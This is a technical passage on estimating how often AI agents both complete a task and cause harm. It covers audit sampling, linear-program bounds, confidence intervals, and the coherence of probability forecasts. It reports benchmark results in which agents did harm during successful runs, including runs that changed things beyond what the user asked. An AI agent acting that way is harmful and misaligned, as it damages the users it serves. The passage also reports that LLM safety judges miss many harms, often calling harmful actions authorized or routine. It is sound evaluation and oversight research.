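The two most precise designs depend on q, so any error in q carries over to the estimate of r. If the true harm rate were 6% instead of 5%, the estimate from audited failures would be one percentage point too low. A company is also less likely to have measured q well than p, particularly if nobody looked for harm in the successful runs. In that case it should audit either successes or a random sample of all runs; the random sample estimates p, q and r together. About nine tenths of the runs in that sample would be successes, so it is hardly more informative about r than an audit of successes alone.

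Whatever the design, the auditor has to choose the runs at random within the group. Checking the successes that a monitor flagged or a customer complained about doesn't estimate r/p.

Grouping can also show where to audit. On SABench, the ambiguous tasks need no auditing. On the other tasks, a reader with the records could find r exactly by checking the 145 harmful runs for success, the 239 failures for harm, or the 1,477 successes for harm. Each check would give 60 harmful successes.

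### Combining several facts

Often a company has a collection of partial facts that no single formula covers. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 runs, half on file tasks and half on email tasks, with these results:

- It succeeds in 4,600 of the file runs and 4,400 of the email runs.
- It does harm in 500 runs, at least 350 of them on file tasks.
- Only 46 of the successful file runs changed anything beyond what the user asked for, so at most 46 of those runs were harmful.

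The formula for grouped bounds needs a harm rate for each group, which the company has only in part. It can instead treat the number of runs in each cell as an unknown. Let f₁, f₂, f₃ and f₄ be the numbers of harmful successes, safe successes, harmful failures and safe failures on file tasks, and e₁ to e₄ the same for email tasks. The facts become equations and inequalities:

- f₁ + f₂ = 4,600 and f₃ + f₄ = 400
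- e₁ + e₂ = 4,400 and e₃ + e₄ = 600
- f₁ + f₃ + e₁ + e₃ = 500
- f₁ + f₃ ≥ 350
- f₁ ≤ 46
- no unknown is negative.

The company wants the largest and smallest possible values of f₁ + e₁. This is a linear program, a problem in which both the quantity of interest and the constraints are sums of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. Standard software solves much larger ones in an instant, but this one is easy by hand. At least 350 harms are on file tasks, so at most 150 are on email tasks, and e₁ is at most 150. Since f₁ is at most 46, there are at most 196 harmful successes. The following table satisfies every constraint and reaches that maximum:

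| | Harmful success | Safe success | Harmful failure | Safe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File tasks | 46 | 4,554 | 304 | 96 |
| Email tasks | 150 | 4,250 | 0 | 600 |

The minimum is 0, since all the harmful runs could be among the 400 failed file runs and 600 failed email runs. So r is between 0 and 1.96%, just below the break-even point. Neither of the last two facts alone would have lowered the upper limit from 5%. Without the 46, all 350 harmful file runs could be successes, and without the 350, every harmful run could be a successful email run.

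Adding up constraints, as in this argument, proves a valid limit even when another combination would give a tighter one. Ji and colleagues rely on this property, known as duality. With a bad model, their method produces a poor combination of constraints, so the limit is looser but still valid.

The software also detects contradictions. If the company had recorded at least 450 harms on file tasks, no table would fit the data, because those tasks can have at most 46 harmful successes and 400 harmful failures.

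Bhardwaj and colleagues use a linear program for pipelines of several agents. They prove that its bounds are the tightest possible given the facts supplied, and that adding an exactly known fact never widens the range. In one test with four agents, each agent's success rate and the rate at which each pair succeeded together guaranteed that all four succeeded at least 24.55% of the time. Adding the rate at which each group of three succeeded together raised this minimum to 41.16%. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) also uses linear programming to find bounds in medical risk assessment, combining known distributions with limits on how far two risks can differ.

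### Allowing for sampling error

So far we have mostly treated p and q as exact. If they come from 200 runs with 180 successes and 10 harms, the measured rates are 90% and 5%, but the long-run rates could differ noticeably.

A safe approach is to calculate a confidence interval for each rate and use the most extreme values. To be 95% confident that both intervals are right, the company can calculate each at 97.5% confidence. The chance that at least one is wrong is then at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%, however the errors in the two rates are related. For these 200 runs, the exact intervals are 84.2% to 94.2% for success and 2.2% to 9.6% for harm. Putting the low ends into the lower limit and the high ends into the upper limit gives a range for r of 0 to 9.6%, nearly twice as wide as the range from the measured rates.

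The interval for p doesn't help here, because the upper limit depends only on q and the lower limit is zero. A company that had planned to use only the upper limit could assign the whole 5% error probability to the harm rate, which would give an upper limit of about 8.3%.

Keeping each run's success and harm results together would narrow the range far more. If 2 of the same 200 runs were recorded as both successful and harmful, the exact 95% interval for r would be 0.1% to 3.6%.

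When the error is split among facts, each additional fact leaves less error for the others. Their intervals get wider, so a new fact can make the final range worse. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this by dividing the error in advance among all the facts they might use. With ten facts, this lowered their guaranteed rate from 24.55% to 23.57%, but after that, adding more of the planned facts could never lower it.

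An agent may still cause harm even if an evaluation finds none. If the true harm rate were 1%, the chance of 299 clean runs would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So 299 clean runs show at 95% confidence that the harm rate q is below 1%, and that r is too, since r can't exceed q. In general, n clean runs give an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Srivastava lists 29 clean runs for a limit of 10% and 2,995 for 0.1%. If one run causes harm, the company needs 473 runs instead of 299 to show that the rate is below 1%.

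The same formula works for an audit of successes. To show that r is below 0.02 when the success rate is 90%, the company has to show that fewer than 2.2% of successes are harmful. Auditing 134 successes and finding no harm in any of them is enough.

These calculations assume that runs are independent and come from the same mix of tasks as deployment. Repeated runs on similar tasks break the first assumption. On SABench's non-ambiguous tasks, 60 of 1,477 successes (4.1%) were harmful. Treating the runs as independent gives an interval of 3.1% to 5.2%. But *Task Success Is Not Enough* built its tasks from 47 templates and gave each task to 11 models, so many runs share the same trap. The paper treats templates as the independent units, which gives an interval twice as wide, from 2.2% to 6.4%. Halving an interval usually takes four times as much data, so those 1,477 runs are about as informative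 as 370 independent ones. By the same reasoning, 299 clean runs on 30 templates would be much weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

### An interval for the range or for r

When the data determine only a range for r, a 95% interval can have a 95% chance of containing the whole range, or a 95% chance of containing the true r. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, pointed out that the second kind can be shorter.

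A confidence interval for r can be narrower than one for the whole range because it usually has to be right at only one end. If the range is wide compared with the sampling error and r is near the top, there is practically no risk that the estimated lower limit will be above r, so the interval can allow a 5% error at the top instead of 2.5%. Since nobody knows which end r is near, the interval allows 5% at both. In large samples, this reduces the margin at each end from 1.96 standard errors to 1.64. *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2007) describes a 90% interval for the range as a 95% interval for the quantity inside it.

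Suppose 1,000 runs give 90% success and 30% harm, so the estimated range for r is 20% to 30%. The standard error is about 1.4 points for the upper limit and at most 1.9 points for the lower limit. The lower limit's standard error depends on r because both rates come from the same runs. A 95% interval for the range is 16.3% to 32.8%, and a 95% interval for r is 16.9% to 32.4%. The difference between these intervals is small compared with the 10-point width of the estimated range, which more runs would not remove.

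The shorter interval fails when the range is very narrow, as it is for an agent that almost never fails. Then r is close to both ends of the range and the interval can miss it on either side, so a nominal 95% interval may contain r only 90% of the time. Imbens and Manski correct this with a margin that grows from 1.64 towards 1.96 standard errors as the range narrows. Stoye found that their proof relied on a hidden assumption, that the estimate of the range's width is unusually precise when the width is near zero, and derived an interval that doesn't need it. The assumption seems reasonable for an agent that almost never fails, because the width is then the failure rate, and its sampling error also shrinks as failures become rarer.

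A company deciding whether to use an agent cares about r, so it should use the shorter interval. Anyone publishing a range for others to use should probably report the longer one, since readers may take either end as the worst case.

### When the judge misses harm

None of these intervals accounts for scoring errors. Evaluators often use a language model to judge whether a run did harm, and such judges miss many harmful runs. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, reproduced the results of a published judge on OS-Harm, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer. The judge caught 39 of 61 harmful runs and wrongly flagged 2 of 89 harmless ones.

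Missed harm matters most if it is concentrated in successful runs, and there is some reason to expect that it is. In two other test environments, Setia and colleagues examined 31 harms missed by a judge that read only the record of the agent's actions and messages. In 27 of them, the judge's stated reasons included that the action was authorized, as instructed or routine. Such reasons are probably easier to give for a run that completes the user's task than for one that visibly goes wrong, though the study did not compare the two.

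Missed harm among successes lowers q and r by the same amount. Suppose that in 10,000 runs an agent has 9,000 successes, of which 460 are harmful, and 1,000 failures, of which 40 are harmful. The judge catches every harmful failure but only half of the harmful successes.

| | True value | Judge's value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate q | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| Joint probability r | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| Fréchet range for r | 0 to 5.0% | 0 to 2.7% |
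| Harm among successes | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| Harm among failures | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Expected value of a run | −5.2 | +1.7 |

The range computed from the judge's scores excludes the true r, and more runs would not fix this. The scores also give the dependence the wrong sign, making harm look more common among failures when it is more common among successes. The last row uses the company's values, which are a gain of 10 for a success, a loss of 300 for harm in a success and a loss of 100 for harm in a failure. Even if the judge scored both outcomes for every run, the company would make the wrong choice.

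If the judge's error rates are known, the company can correct for them. Let s be the share of harmful successes that the judge catches and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. When a share c of successes are really harmful, the judge flags sc + f(1 − c) of them, so

c = (share flagged − f)/(s − f).

Suppose the OS-Harm judge had carried out the earlier audit and flagged 3 of 300 successes. At its false-alarm rate of 2 in 89, it would flag about 7 of 300 even if none were harmful, so the 3 flags are not evidence of any harm. The judge could also have missed harmful runs. If it made no false alarms on these runs and caught 64% of the harm, the upper limit for harm among successes would rise from 2.89% to 4.5%, and the limit for r from 2.6% to about 4.1%. The 64% is uncertain because it comes from 61 harmful runs on a different benchmark.

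A second judge with different evidence can catch some of the harms the first one misses. Setia and colleagues gave one judge the agent's record and another the state of the computer afterwards. Of 127 harms, the first judge caught 60%, the second caught 78%, and at least one of them caught 86%. On OS-Harm, however, false alarms rose from 6 to 15 of 86 harmless runs when a run was flagged if either judge flagged it.

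The company can also have people check a random sample of the successes that the judge cleared. In the example, the judge flagged 230 successes and cleared 8,770, of which 230 were harmful. Checking 300 of the cleared successes would find about 8 harmful ones, and the exact interval for 8 in 300 is 1.2% to 5.2%. That implies between about 100 and 455 missed harms, and adding the 230 that the judge caught puts r between 3.3% and 6.9%. This is well above the break-even point of 2%, so the company should reject the agent that looked better on the judge's scores.

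## Applying the bounds to forecasts for a single action

In the earlier database example, a forecaster gave a proposed change a 90% chance of working and a 5% chance of doing damage. The change has never been run, so the company can only judge the forecaster by its record on other actions. The usual standard is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated for success if 90% of the actions it rated at 90% succeed, and the same holds for every other probability it gives.

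In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), agents estimate at each step the probability that the whole task will end in success, given everything that has happened so far. Such a forecast could be perfectly calibrated and contain no information about harm. Adding an equally well-calibrated forecast of harm still does not determine r.

### Two worlds with the same calibrated forecasts

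Suppose an unpredictable random number between 0 and 1 determines how each action turns out. The action succeeds if the number is below 0.9. In the first world, it does harm if the number is below 0.05, and in the second, if the number is above 0.95.

In both worlds, the best possible forecasts are 0.9 for success and 0.05 for harm, and these forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But the joint probability r is 0.05 in the first world, where every harm comes with a success, and 0 in the second.

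Scoring the two forecasts for accuracy doesn't distinguish the two worlds either. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average score is 0.09 for success and 0.0475 for harm in both worlds. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) makes a similar point about human experts, whose forecasts of separate quantities can each be exactly right even when the quantities depend on each other.

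### Testing a stated joint probability

If the forecaster also states r, the company can check it against the Fréchet bounds. Suppose the forecaster gives p = 0.9, q = 0.05 and r = 0.08. The four outcomes then have these probabilities:

| | Harm | No harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Failure | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 |

The cells add up to 1, as they do for any r, but the probability of harmful failure (q − r) is negative. The forecaster has made "success and harm" more likely than harm itself, which is impossible, so the forecast is called incoherent.

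Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the profit per unit staked that someone could guarantee by betting at the stated probabilities. Here, a bettor could buy half a unit of "harm" for 0.025 and sell half a unit of "success and harm" for 0.04. This guarantees a profit of at least 0.015, because whenever the bettor owes money on the second bet, the first pays the same amount. Andrews and Sarkar show that the guaranteed profit equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecast coherent, measured by the largest change to any one probability.

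The smallest adjustment here moves q and r to 0.065 each and leaves p at 0.9, which is also the nearest coherent forecast by squared distance. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that every incoherent forecast has a coherent replacement that scores better whatever happens. The table shows the sum of the Brier scores for success, harm and both occurring together (lower is better).

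| What happens | Original forecast | Repaired forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful success | 1.75890 | 1.75845 |
| Safe success | 0.01890 | 0.01845 |
| Harmful failure | 1.71890 | 1.68845 |
| Safe failure | 0.81890 | 0.81845 |

The guarantee covers only the total score, so if 5% was the right chance of harm, the repair has made that forecast worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model assigns a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent forecast is 0.45 for both. If the true probabilities were 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was correct before the repair and is 0.05 too high after it.

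They also tested repairs on GPT-5.1's answers to 1,587 forecasting questions. Moving to the nearest coherent forecast improved the Brier score by 2.8%. A small model trained to reconcile the forecasts after reading GPT-5.1's reasoning improved it by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% without the reasoning. So it is worth finding out why the numbers conflict before averaging them. If the 8% came from a detailed account of how the change would both work and destroy data, and the 5% was a quick guess, the company should raise q to 0.08. If the 5% came from a forecaster with a long record of forecasting harm, it should lower r to 0.05. With the company's earlier values for success and harm, the change isn't worth making under any of these repairs.

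Passing the test is weak evidence that r is right. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.05, every r from 0 to 0.05 passes, including the answers for both worlds above. A forecaster who always sets r to p times q will always pass, as will one who answers 50% to all three questions.

### How language models do on conjunctions

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used the Fréchet bounds as one of ten tests in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. For each test, they took 200 sets of related questions from forecasting sites and 300 from news articles, and asked a model each question separately. They counted a failure when the answers were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the Fréchet test on 24% of the forecasting-site sets and 23% of the news sets.

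o1-mini did worse when the questions included a conditional probability. The chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A should equal the chance of both, and it failed this test on 41% and 66% of the sets. It did worse partly because this test requires an exact value, while the Fréchet test accepts a range.

Newer models seldom make the basic mistake of rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone. On 50 items testing this in *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 made no errors, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made errors on 5% and Mistral Large on 10%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models also did very well on nested outcomes, such as bitcoin ending the year above $200,000 or above $220,000. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training on forecasting questions cut an 8-billion-parameter model's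 average violation of the Fréchet bounds from 0.016 to 0.004. But the violation for conditional probabilities fell only from 0.039 to 0.033, and forecasts for an event and its opposite became less consistent.

A model's accuracy can depend on how a question is worded. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, on a well-known psychology problem. Jev had to choose whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. It was right in all 500 responses to the original wording and wrong in all 500 responses to an edited version. Jev may have learned the answer to the famous version without learning the rule that two things together can't be more likely than either one alone.

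In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the probability of an event directly, and for the separate probabilities needed to calculate it. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and calculated probabilities differed by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Weaker models had much larger gaps when the event was a conjunction and the evidence was in words. Near a probability of 50%, their average gaps were equivalent to about 16 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 20 for Claude Haiku 5.5, compared with 2 or 3 points on a simpler diagnosis task. The correct probabilities in these tests were all between 10% and 90%, so the gaps may differ for a 5% chance of harm. But if r can only lie between 0 and 5%, even an error of 1.5 points could change the company's decision.

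Coherent answers can still be inaccurate. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked models for the probabilities of all four combinations of two events. They asked human forecasters only about the separate events and multiplied those forecasts. The best human group beat the best model by 0.026 on the Brier score for single questions, and by 0.054 with the combinations included. The models were from 2024, but the result is a reason to compare any forecaster's stated r with the product pq.

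### Ways to ask for r

The company can get r from several different questions. The last column gives the coherent answers when p = 0.9 and q = 0.05.

| Question | How to get r | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that the action succeeds and does harm? | use the answer | 0 to 5% |
| If it succeeds, how likely is harm? | multiply by p | 0 to 5.6% |
| If it does harm, how likely is success? | multiply by q | 0 to 100% |
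| How likely is each of the four outcomes? | use the first outcome | any four that add up to 100% |

Asking for r directly is simple, but small probabilities are hard to express. Jev, for instance, returns only two decimal places, so it can give only six coherent answers from 0 to 0.05.

The second question matches what a user wants to know about finished work, but the forecaster can easily give an answer that sounds low and is still impossible. For example, an 8% chance of harm given success would make r 7.2%, which is more than the total chance of harm. Asking the forecaster for the chance of harm given failure instead of q avoids this, because any three probabilities for success, harm given success and harm given failure are coherent, and q can be calculated from them.

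The third question works better for an action that will probably succeed and is unlikely to do harm. Every answer is coherent as long as q is at most p and p + q is at most 1. Errors also matter less, because an error of 10 percentage points in the answer changes r by only half a point. The company can compare the answer directly with its 40% break-even point. To answer the question, a forecaster judges whether the harm would most likely come from a change that worked or from one that failed halfway.

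In Potash's results, whether direct or conditional questions worked better depended on the model. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answer differed widely from the one calculated from its separate probabilities, the calculated answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answers had smaller errors on average. A company that uses one forecaster often should try several questions and keep the one that scores best.

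The fourth question needs all four outcomes in a single query. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Jev separate yes-or-no questions about three labels, exactly one of which applied. Jev's three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. A multiple-choice question forces the total to 1, but using one also changed each label's probability by an average of 0.09. So a forecaster that is calibrated on one form of question may not be calibrated on another.

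When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about 14 overlapping ranges for a stock's next-day return in one query, nearly all the incoherence disappeared. But coherent forecasts aren't necessarily accurate. In tests by Yuan, Alur and colleagues, a language model without special training made a set of forecasts fully consistent but worsened their Brier score by 4%.

### Scoring all four outcomes

After the action, exactly one of the four outcomes has happened, so the company can score the whole forecast. It should use a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect the best score when they state what they believe. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both proper. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that happened.

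An improper scoring rule can encourage forecasters to ignore rare harm. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who believes harm has a 5% chance and reports 5% expects a penalty of 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. Reporting 0% lowers the expected penalty to 0.05.

Suppose a forecaster in the second world, where only failures do harm, gets p and q exactly right and multiplies them to get r. The table compares the forecasts with what we'd expect in 1,000 actions.

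| Outcome | Forecast | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful success | 45 | 0 |
| Safe success | 855 | 900 |
| Harmful failure | 5 | 50 |
| Safe failure | 95 | 50 |

The forecaster is perfectly calibrated for success (900 actions) and for harm (50 actions), but its probabilities for all four combinations of the two are wrong. To check these, the company groups actions by the probability the forecaster gave to harmful success and compares it with how often harmful success happened in each group. It then does the same for the other three combinations.

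The Brier score for four outcomes sums the squared errors over all the cells. If p and q are right and r is off by δ, every cell is off by δ, so the expected score is worse by 4δ². For this forecaster that is 4 × 0.045² = 0.0081, which raises the average score by only 4%, from 0.185 to 0.193. The logarithmic score rises by 33%, from 0.394 to 0.524, mainly because the forecaster gave harmful failure a chance of 0.5% and it happened 5% of the time. The logarithmic score is therefore more sensitive to mistakes about rare outcomes, but it becomes infinite if an outcome forecast at zero occurs.

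Forecasts of rare outcomes also take many actions to check. In the second world, the mistake would show up fairly soon, because if harmful success really had a 4.5% chance, 66 actions without one would be less than 5% likely. In the first world, the true r is 0.05 and the forecast is 0.045, and it would take about 7,600 actions for that difference to reach two standard errors.

The company can only score actions that go ahead. If it blocks every action with a forecast r above 0.02, it will never find out whether those forecasts were too high. Running a random sample of the blocked actions in a sandbox would give it some evidence.

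### Averaging the bounds over many actions

Forecasts for individual actions can narrow the range for r even if nobody forecasts r itself. Suppose half of an agent's proposed actions have forecasts of p = 1.0 and q = 0.08, and the other half have p = 0.8 and q = 0.02. The averages are 0.9 and 0.05, so r is between 0 and 0.05.

Calculating the bounds for each action first gives a much narrower range. If an action is certain to succeed, any harm it does occurs together with success, so r is exactly 0.08 for the first half. For the second half, r is between 0 and 0.02. The average over all actions is therefore between 0.04 and 0.05. This is the same grouping argument used earlier for task types, except that the forecasts define the groups.

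The company can also decide about each kind of action separately. With its earlier values, an action of the first kind is worth −14 even though it is certain to succeed, and an action of the second kind is worth between 2 and 6, so the company should allow only the second kind.

The narrower range is valid if the forecasts are calibrated as pairs. Among all actions with the same two forecasts, the share that succeed must equal p and the share that do harm must equal q. Calibrating each forecast separately is not enough. Suppose the success forecasts are again 1.0 or 0.8 and the harm forecasts 0.08 or 0.02, but all four combinations are equally common:

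| Success forecast | Harm forecast | Actual success rate | Actual harm rate | Lower limit from forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.08 | 100% | 0% | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 100% | 0% | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 80% | 16% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 80% | 4% | 0 |

Each forecast is calibrated by itself. For example, actions with a harm forecast of 0.08 do harm 8% of the time, the average of 0% and 16%. The averaged lower limit is 0.025, but the true r could be 0, because all the harm occurs in the last two rows, where failures are common enough that every harmful action could be a failed one.

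The company doesn't need to check every pair of forecasts, which would take a lot of data. The lower limit depends only on actions whose two forecasts add up to more than 1, and it holds if the average forecasts for that group match its actual success and harm rates. For the upper limit, the company has to check the average success forecast for actions where it is lower than the harm forecast, and the average harm forecast for all other actions.

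The check on the first group matters most when the success forecasts are close to 1. If the actions rated certain to succeed do so only 96% of the time, up to half of the harmful ones could be failures, and the lower limit for all actions drops from 0.04 to 0.02, or to zero if they succeed 92% of the time.
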